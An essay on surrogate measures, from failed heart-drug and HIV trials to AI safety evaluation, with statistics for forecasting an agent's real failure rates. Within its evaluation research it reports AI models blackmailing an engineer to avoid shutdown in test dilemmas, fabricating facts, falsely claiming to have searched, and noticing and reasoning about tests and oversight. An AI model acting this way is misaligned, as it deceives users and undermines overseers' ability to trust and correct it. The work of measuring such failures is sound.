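After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets report that these irregular rhythms are associated with a nearly fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these rhythms well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, although no trial had shown that suppressing the rhythms saved lives. Eventually, more than 200,000 people a year took the drugs in the United States.

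The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths among heart attack survivors with mild symptoms or none. Its researchers first gave each patient one of the drugs and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 responded, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, as measured by the surrogate, in every patient being compared.

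The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
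| Total | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on the placebo. A doctor who treated 20 such patients would have seen, on average, about one extra death in ten months, which would be nearly impossible to notice without a control group. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems would not have alerted the doctor either, because they were about equally common in the two groups.

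The drugs caused deaths through a path that did not involve the extra beats, so counting those beats did not reveal the harm, as in the last of Fleming and DeMets's diagrams. Most of the additional deaths were from irregular rhythms, so the drugs may have caused fatal rhythms in some patients while suppressing the milder ones doctors were counting. But there were also more deaths from shock after a new heart attack, and the final report describes the mechanisms as unknown. The extra beats may also have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would have done little to offset the harm.

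The trial continued with moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that this part also ended early, after too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

### Torcetrapib

The drug torcetrapib raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol by blocking a protein that transfers cholesterol between particles in the blood. HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib.

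After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and low-density lipoprotein (LDL), or "bad", cholesterol had fallen by 25%. Both changes should have helped patients. But the hazard ratio for death was 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19, and the hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.25. The excess deaths ended the trial early, in December 2006.

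This time the researchers had some evidence of how the drug might have caused harm that the surrogate did not reflect. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Among patients on torcetrapib, those whose potassium fell more than average were more likely to die, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. *Spotlight on HDL-raising therapies* attributes the hormonal effects to torcetrapib itself, because other drugs that block the same protein did not raise blood pressure.

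Torcetrapib therefore probably had the same kind of problem as the heart rhythm drugs, an effect unrelated to the one doctors intended. But Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful. They also could not tell whether raising HDL cholesterol in this way had any benefit that the side effects outweighed. If it had none, the surrogate would also have failed in the way the first diagram shows, because it would be correlated with heart disease without causing it.

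Success with an earlier cholesterol drug would not have reliably predicted torcetrapib's effect on deaths. Fleming and DeMets describe a Scandinavian trial in which simvastatin, a drug similar to atorvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. A researcher who used that trial to interpret torcetrapib's effect on LDL cholesterol would have expected fewer deaths.

### HIV viral load

HIV research has produced a surrogate that failed and another that has held up. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so researchers in the early 1990s hoped that a drug's effect on the CD4 count would predict its effect on AIDS and death. In the 16 major trials that Fleming and DeMets summarise, the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. The CD4 result therefore matched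 the clinical outcome in nine of the 16 trials, little better than chance.

Concorde, a trial of 1,749 people with HIV, compared starting the drug zidovudine immediately with waiting for symptoms. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher over three years. But 95 people in that group died, compared with 76 in the group that waited.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a much better surrogate. Fleming and DeMets still doubted it in 1996, because the new drugs reduced viral load substantially but only briefly. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues reported that viral load, combined with CD4 counts, had already replaced clinical outcomes in some AIDS trials. Regulators have since approved many HIV drugs based on lasting viral suppression.

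Viral load succeeded as a surrogate partly because HIV causes AIDS and these drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come from lowering viral load. The CD4 count measures only part of the damage the virus does. Drug combinations also solved the problem of brief effects by keeping the virus suppressed for years. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's toxicity, so trials have to monitor that separately.

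### When waiting costs lives

The best argument for using surrogates is that people can also die because of the wait for the real outcome. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, a new drug improves a surrogate, and a trial that counts deaths would take two more years. If the drug would prevent a fifth of the deaths, waiting means 4,000 more people die, and if it would increase deaths by a fifth, releasing it now means the same number of extra deaths. With these numbers, early release saves lives on average as long as the drug is more likely to help than to harm. Fleming and DeMets ask for far more certainty, with error rates of 2.5% to 10% for any surrogate that replaces the outcome in a definitive trial.

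The argument for relying on a surrogate is strongest for a deadly disease with no good treatment, as AIDS was. It is much weaker for a drug like flecainide when many potential users have mild or no symptoms. They have less to gain, and a toxic drug could kill people who would otherwise have lived. Regulators sometimes compromise by approving a drug based on a surrogate and requiring its maker to confirm the benefit later.

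A surrogate may also save little time. Time to progression was a good surrogate in ovarian cancer partly because most patients died within a year of progression, which also meant that trials using it would not have finished much sooner.

Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates mainly in early trials, to decide which treatments to test in a large trial that measures real outcomes. A company with five ways of retraining its coding agent could likewise use a surrogate to pick the most promising one, and run the 2.2 million sessions of a direct comparison only for that one.

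### Questions for an evaluator

Anyone who proposes a surrogate for an AI failure should be able to answer these questions:

- How does the surrogate lead to the failure, and how else could the failure happen? If the agent can delete a protected file without any change in the surrogate, improving the surrogate may leave that path open.
- For which safety measures has someone compared the surrogate with the real failure rate? A surrogate that works for filters may not work for retraining, just as blood pressure may not work for cholesterol drugs.
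- How much must the surrogate improve before a fall in the failure rate becomes likely? A statistically significant improvement may still be too small.
- Could the safety measure change how well the test detects the surrogate? Fleming and DeMets raised this concern about a trial of finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer. Counting cancers found by biopsy cut the required sample to about a third of the more than 50,000 men that a trial of symptoms or deaths might need. But finasteride also altered the blood test that doctors used to decide whom to biopsy, and it shrank the prostate, which could change the rate of false positives.
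- What new failures could the safety measure cause, and which measurements would detect them? Torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol gave no warning of the danger, but its effect on blood pressure did.

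## Checking whether a surrogate tracks an AI system's failures in real use

AI evaluators routinely use surrogates, though they rarely call them that. For example, a developer may report how often its model wrongly complies with several hundred difficult requests, hoping that this rate rises and falls with the rate of failures its users will encounter. OpenAI has published enough figures to test whether this is true for some of its own models, and the results are mixed.

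### What evaluators measure instead

For the coding agent, the main candidates are:

| Surrogate | Example for the coding agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on deliberately hard prompts | How often it deletes a protected file on tasks built to tempt it | How often customers set such tasks, and failures on ordinary tasks |
| Milder versions of the failure | How often it deletes any file without asking | Whether the safety measure affects mild and serious failures equally |
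| Readings of internal activity | How often a detector finds signs that it is disregarding an instruction | Failures without that sign, such as confusing two files |
| Probability of a telltale word | The chance that its next command is a delete command | Whether the file mattered, and files lost in other ways |

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes its hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so the prompts test a new model on its predecessors' weaknesses. The score also depends on the grader. On hard prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

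Milder failures are easier to count, but they can exaggerate a difference between models, as failures to refuse did in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*.

A telltale word has a similar weakness, because it can become less common while failures stay just as frequent. If the coding agent issues a delete command in 5% of sessions, and one in 5,000 of those sessions destroys a protected file, the failure rate is one in 100,000 sessions. Retraining could halve the number of delete commands just by teaching the agent to leave temporary files alone, and customers would lose as many protected files as before.

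Readings of internal activity are the newest of these surrogates. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

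Evaluators may come to depend on readings of a model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading a model's replies and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. But to use an internal reading as a surrogate for deleted files, a company would still have to compare it with the number of files its customers lose.

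### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers made this kind of comparison when they tested a method called deployment simulation. They take a real conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grader then checks the reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies flagged in each category is the forecast of the candidate's rate in real use. After the candidate's release, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations.

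Deployment simulation is closer to a direct test than to a surrogate because it counts the target failures themselves on requests that people really made. The study also reports the failure rates in real use, so we can check the hard prompts against them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but they had not looked at the outcomes.

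Hard prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories. Across three successive releases, that gives 27 changes in real failure rates to predict. The top row of this table contains the study's headline result, 92% against 54%, and the published figures for each category are enough to work out the others:

| Cases considered | Simulation predicted the right direction | Hard prompts predicted the right direction |
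|---|---|---|
| The real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The real rate changed by less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The method's own figure changed by at least 1.5 times | 10 of 12 | 13 of 17 |

The bottom row matters most to an evaluator, who sees the forecast before release and learns the size of the real change only afterwards. The two methods are much closer on that measure, and with so few cases, either could be better. Also, three of the hard prompts' six misses in the top row were ties, because no model had failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism. Those prompts therefore gave no prediction, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

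Hard prompts did worse at predicting the size of a change. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the hard prompts about hate fell 87%, from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real use fell 53%, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 replies.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are always far more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts roughly 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. A method based only on such differences between categories would achieve a high correlation without predicting what would change with a new model.

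### Where the simulation failed

The researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average, so it gave no overall improvement. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less.

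A company that wants to know whether retraining worked can't assume the failure rate stayed the same, because that is what it is testing. But the simulation sometimes forecast large changes that did not happen. GPT-5.2 presented information as true in 268 of every 100,000 replies even though its reasoning indicated that the information was not true. The simulation forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 322. A developer who had trained the model to stop fabricating facts would have concluded from the simulation that the training had halved the rate, when the rate had risen by a fifth.

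The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the rate roughly tripled when the simulation had predicted a roughly sixfold fall.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own deployment. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reproduced the real failure rates. This one did not, which meant that the biggest errors came from the simulation itself rather than from changes in what users asked. Without the simulation's errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software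 that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed it.

Any company can run this check before a release by replaying the current model's past conversations through that same model. If the simulated failure rate differs from the known real rate, the company has found a fault in its simulation before relying on it.

The method can't detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts its lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages. In 200,000 replayed sessions, the old coding agent would delete a protected file about twice, and the retrained agent most likely wouldn't delete any. Replaying real sessions makes each trial more representative of customer use, but comparing the two agents would still require about 1.1 million sessions per version.

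New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected. The researchers assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The audit found none, which under that assumption rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. When they applied the audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, which that model had introduced, but this is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common.

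Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

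### Whether the model noticed the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over hand-written tests is that they are harder to recognise as tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six groups of traditional tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

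They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test while it was working:

| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. A second model read the reasoning and the actions, and judged that these thoughts influenced decisions far more in the alignment tests than in the simulation. This is some evidence that models act on their suspicions, though a more direct experiment would remove the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changed.

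All of these results come from chats, where the simulation needs only the text of the conversation. Replaying a coding session is harder, because the agent's next step depends on files, programs and network services that may have changed. The company also can't run an untested agent on live systems, since it might cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's researchers used another model to simulate the responses to the agent's commands, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model was given a real session and a simulated one that began the same way, and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. This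 raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on the same kind of internal traffic.

A simulation that fools a judge could still give the wrong number of deletions. For example, if the agent moves a protected file to another folder and later empties that folder, the simulating model has to keep track of where the file went. Running the agent's commands in a real copy of the project is safer for this purpose than having a model invent the responses.

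### Training on the surrogate

The hard prompts in OpenAI's study were at least an independent measurement. A surrogate becomes much less trustworthy if developers train the model to do well on it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by behaving badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of them, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

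Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from a different kind of example, using 1/28 as much text. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. The reasoning in the advice seems to have mattered a lot. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

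Two ways of training produced almost the same test score. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. In that audit, training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour, while the model trained to give advice did best of those they compared. They saw something similar in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

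Prentice's criterion is meant to exclude this pattern, in which knowing how a model was trained still helps to predict its behaviour once we know its test score. But the audit is itself a test, so the experiment shows only that one surrogate failed to track another, and neither figure is a failure rate among users.

Training on principles generalized further, even without examples of dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit lasted through additional training.

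A model's earlier training can also change how its later training generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they should follow, then gave both the same final training. The models ended up with different values. An evaluator who inspected only the final training data would have had no reason to expect this difference.

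Optimising for a test can produce a fix that also works outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods that improved scores on several safety tests at once, for ten kinds of failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Using several tests may have helped, since a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them.

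Still, narrow fixes seem to be common. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a test of that knowledge would be misleading. More generally, penalising a visible warning sign during training can remove the sign but leave the behaviour.

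For the coding agent, this means the company should keep some hard tasks out of training, including kinds of task unlike those in the training data. Testing only on new examples of the kinds used in training would not reveal a fix that works only on those kinds.

### A line through three releases

If the company has used the same hard tasks on earlier versions of its agent, it can try to convert a test score into a real failure rate. Customers run 10 million relevant sessions a week, so it can measure each released version's real rate quite precisely by counting lost files. Let the figures for three releases be as follows:

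| Version | Failures on hard tasks | Deletions per million sessions in real use |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 20% | 40 |
| Second release | 10% | 25 |
| Third release (the old agent) | 5% | 10 |
| Retrained agent | 0.5% | unknown |

The natural method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the score $x$ and the real rate $r$:

$$\log r=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

Here the slope $\alpha$ is exactly 1, so a tenfold fall in the score predicts a tenfold fall in the real rate. The line fits well, with all three real rates within 16% of it. For the retrained agent, it predicts 1.1 deletions per million sessions, almost exactly the rate the company hoped for.

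The uncertainty is enormous, however. With $z=\log x$ for each of $n$ releases, $\bar z$ for their average and $z_0$ for the new agent, the 95% prediction interval for the logarithm of the new rate is

$$\log\hat r\;\pm\;t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(z_0-\bar z)^2}{\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2}}$$

where $s$ measures how far the known points scatter around the line. Fitting a slope and an intercept uses up two of the three data points, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. Three points can easily lie close to a line by luck, so the multiplier $t$ has to be 12.7, where a large sample would need about 2. The square root is also large, at 3.3, because the new score is far below any of the old ones.

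The resulting interval runs from one deletion in 1.8 billion sessions to one in 480. The upper end is about 200 times the old agent's failure rate, so the company can't even conclude that the retrained agent is safer. The new score is also uncertain. If there are 1,000 hard tasks, 0.5% is only five failures, and the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

The company could narrow the interval by assuming that the real rate is proportional to the score, which fixes the slope at 1. The same three releases would then give an interval from one in 1.8 million to one in 490,000, and the retraining would look like a clear success, but all the extra precision would come from the assumption.

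OpenAI's data suggest that this is a bad assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used this method to forecast GPT-5.4's failures from hard-prompt scores, fitting a separate line for each category through GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the eight categories where the scores varied, the published figures give slopes from about −1 to 0.8. Two are negative, which means that models with more failures on the hard prompts tended to have fewer in real use.

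Sexual content was one of these. Its score rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, so the line predicted that the real rate would fall to 54 per 100,000 replies, but it was 110. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate. The forecast for hate was about half the real rate, but its 95% interval would have extended past 100% of replies.

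### What would count as validation

More releases would make the interval much narrower. If the company had ten, spread over the same range of scores and scattered just as closely around the same line, $t$ would fall to 2.3 and the interval for the retrained agent would run from one in 2.5 million to one in 340,000. That would be good evidence of a reduction in the failure rate. The company could also calculate how far the score must fall before the interval excludes the old agent's failure rate, a threshold like the one Burzykowski and Buyse defined for medical trials. With these ten releases, the score would have to fall from 5% to about 2.5%.

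Several of the ten releases should have had a safety measure like the one under test. If the releases differ mainly in size or general ability, the surrogate could predict failures well across all ten but stop doing so as soon as the company trains against deletions. Similarly, the link between irregular heartbeats and death no longer held once doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the heartbeats. Releases whose safety measures failed in real use would be especially informative, because the company could see whether the surrogate had detected the failure.

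The company should also write down each forecast, with its interval, before release, and choose in advance how to score it. In OpenAI's study, the researchers found an error in their hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Correcting it made those forecasts more accurate, and the number of categories in which the simulation beat them fell from eight of nine to six. The probability of the simulation having so large an average advantage, if the two methods were equally good, rose from 0.6% to 4.7%. The researchers also found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's real rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which had made the simulation look better than it was. Because they had registered their earlier forecasts, readers can see how much each correction changed the results.

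A useful surrogate must then predict better than a forecast of no change, including for releases where something did change. One good prediction isn't enough, since a coin toss gets the direction right half the time. Predicting the direction correctly for nine out of ten releases would be fairly convincing, because guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

The coding agent is a favourable case for checking a surrogate because the old version deletes about 100 protected files a week, so the company can soon find out after each release whether its forecast was right. For a failure that happens once in a billion sessions, the company would wait about two years for a single case. It could validate the surrogate only on more common failures, and would have to argue that the rare one behaves the same way.

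## Borrowing evidence from earlier models

A company that wants to count the target failure itself rather than a surrogate can borrow data from an earlier model, which may have been in real use for months.

Suppose the company has released its retrained coding agent and found two deletions of protected files in 1,000,000 sessions. It then builds another agent on a new model, with the same safety training. It can run only 20,000 test sessions before release, and it sees no deletions in them. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 15 failures per 100,000 sessions for the new agent, which is 75 times the rate observed in the earlier one. The company would like to use the million earlier sessions as evidence about the new agent.

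### Counting old sessions at a discount

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, gives each old session a fraction of the weight of a new one. Let $\theta$ be the new agent's failure rate and $D_0$ the old data. The likelihood $L(\theta\mid D_0)$ is the probability of getting the old data if the rate were $\theta$. The prior for the new test is then

$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

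where $\pi_0$ is the prior before any data. The weight $a_0$ runs from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them in full.

A common choice for $\pi_0$ is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. The researchers in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used it so that a category with no failures would not produce a forecast of exactly zero. With this choice, the power prior only requires addition. If the old agent failed $x_0$ times in $n_0$ sessions and the new one $x$ times in $n$, the posterior is

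$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}\left(\tfrac12+a_0x_0+x,\;\tfrac12+a_0(n_0-x_0)+n-x\right)$$

At half weight, the million old sessions with two failures count as 500,000 sessions with one failure. Adding the 20,000 clean sessions gives a 95% ceiling of 0.75 per 100,000. Other weights give these results:

| Weight of the old data | Old sessions counted | 95% ceiling per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
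| 0.01 | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.54 |

(The ceiling without borrowing is 9.6 rather than 15 because the Jeffreys prior already favours very low rates.)

To lower the ceiling from 9.6 to 0.75 by testing alone, the company would need about 256,000 clean sessions instead of 20,000. But almost all of the improvement comes from the earlier agent's evidence. With that evidence at half weight, the ceiling would have been 0.78 before the company ran any sessions with the new agent, so the new test lowered it by only 4%.

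The choice of weight therefore matters far more than the test. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) shows that fully compatible old data should count in full, so the company has to base any discount on how different it expects the two agents to be. A company with several earlier agents can use the software package *hdbayes* (2025) to weight each one's data separately, giving the most weight to the most similar agent.

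Giving too much weight to results from an old model can make an evaluation worse. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated eight language models answering 30 questions, then made small random changes to each model's abilities to represent an update, and ranked the updated models. Adding results from the original models improved the ranking when there were few trials of the updated ones. But with 16 old trials per question, adding them made the ranking less accurate as new trials accumulated, because the new results alone would have produced the correct ranking.

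In that simulation, the models answered between 30% and 75% of questions correctly, so even a few new trials could correct the prior. The coding agent's 20,000 sessions, by contrast, contain no failures.

### Learning the weight from several models

A hierarchical model estimates how much to borrow from how much earlier models differed from one another. It treats each model's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution. One version, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses for different kinds of task, is

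$$x_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j),\qquad \theta_j\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate and $\nu$ measures how similar the rates are. For given values of these, the estimate for model $j$ is

$$\hat\theta_j=\frac{x_j+\nu\mu}{n_j+\nu}$$

so $\nu$ acts like a number of borrowed sessions. If earlier models had nearly the same failure rate, $\nu$ is large and the new model's estimate stays close to the average. If their rates varied widely, $\nu$ is small and the new model's own results count for more. With an average of 2 per million, $\nu=500{,}000$ and a clean test of 20,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.9 per million.

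But a company may have only four or five comparable models, which is too few to estimate the spread well and much too few to show how often a model is far worse than the rest. Under the beta distribution just described, the chance that a new model's rate exceeds 50 per million is about one in 70 billion. Under a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it is about one in 100,000. Five earlier models with rates near the average would fit either distribution, so the company's confidence that the new agent isn't an outlier would come mostly from its choice of distribution.

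Evaluators have so far used hierarchical models mainly to measure capabilities. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, presents a framework for evaluations, including those with 20 or fewer results per task. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to cover both.

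Evaluators cannot use that example's settings for rare failures. Luettgau and colleagues use a mildly informative prior centred on a score of 50%, and on the log-odds scale they use, a rate of one in 100,000 is more than ten standard deviations below that centre. They recommend checking what a prior implies before seeing any data, which would expose this problem.

### What exchangeability demands

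A hierarchical model depends on exchangeability. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines outcomes as exchangeable if seeing the values without their labels would not help anyone guess which label belongs to which value. The failure rates of several agents can be exchangeable even if they all differ, as long as nobody had a reason beforehand to expect a particular agent's rate to be higher or lower.

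Suppose the new coding agent can run its own cleanup scripts across a customer's whole computer, while the earlier agents could work only inside one project folder. An engineer shown the agents' deletion rates without names would guess that the highest belonged to the new agent, so the rates are not exchangeable. They would also not be exchangeable if the company expected each release to be safer than the last.

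Evidence from an earlier model may not apply to a new one even if both receive the same safety training, because the training acts on a different starting model. In the *Model Spec Midtraining* experiment, two models with identical final training ended up with different values because they had been trained on different text beforehand. Failure rates can also change considerably between releases. In OpenAI's study, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

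Users may change too. Suppose one of the earlier agent's two deletions happened in 900,000 sessions on small projects and the other in 100,000 sessions on large ones, giving observed rates of 1.1 and 10 per million. If half of the new agent's sessions are on large projects, these rates imply an overall rate of 5.6 per million instead of 2. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* makes this adjustment by weighting each kind of task by its expected share of use. But a rate based on a single failure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for large projects runs from 0.25 to 56 per million.

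FDA suggests including known differences like these in the statistical model, after which it may be reasonable to treat the remaining differences as exchangeable. The company can also correct for bias explicitly. If it has good evidence that the new tools triple the failure rate, it can count each old session as a third of a session, which raises the half-weight ceiling from 0.75 to 2.1 per 100,000. Both methods require the company to know what has changed and roughly how much it matters.

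The measurements must match as well. If the company found the earlier deletions through customer complaints but uses a program to find them in tests, the million old sessions may contain deletions that nobody reported.

### Why a clean test cannot trigger the discount

Statisticians have long worried about old data that turn out to be misleading, and many of their methods borrow less when the new data disagree. The robust mixture prior is a popular one. It combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one:

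$$\pi(\theta)=w\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

The company chooses $w$ beforehand, as its probability that the old data apply to the new agent. The test results then change it to

$$w'=\frac{w\,m_{\text{old}}}{w\,m_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}}$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{vague}}$ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the observed result. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares this method with power priors and describes the same updating of the weight.

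Take the half-weight power prior as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the Jeffreys prior as $\pi_{\text{vague}}$, and start from $w=50\%$. The weight on the old data changes as follows:

| Deletions in the new agent's 20,000 sessions | Weight on the old data after the test | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 37% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 37% |
| 2 | 64% | 18% |
| 3 | 9% | 6% |

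A clean test strengthens the borrowing because a clean result was much more likely under the old data (94%) than under the vague prior (0.4%), which spreads its probability over all rates from 0 to 100%. The resulting ceiling is 0.76 per 100,000, almost the same as without protection against conflict. Starting from $w=10\%$ raises the ceiling only to 0.86.

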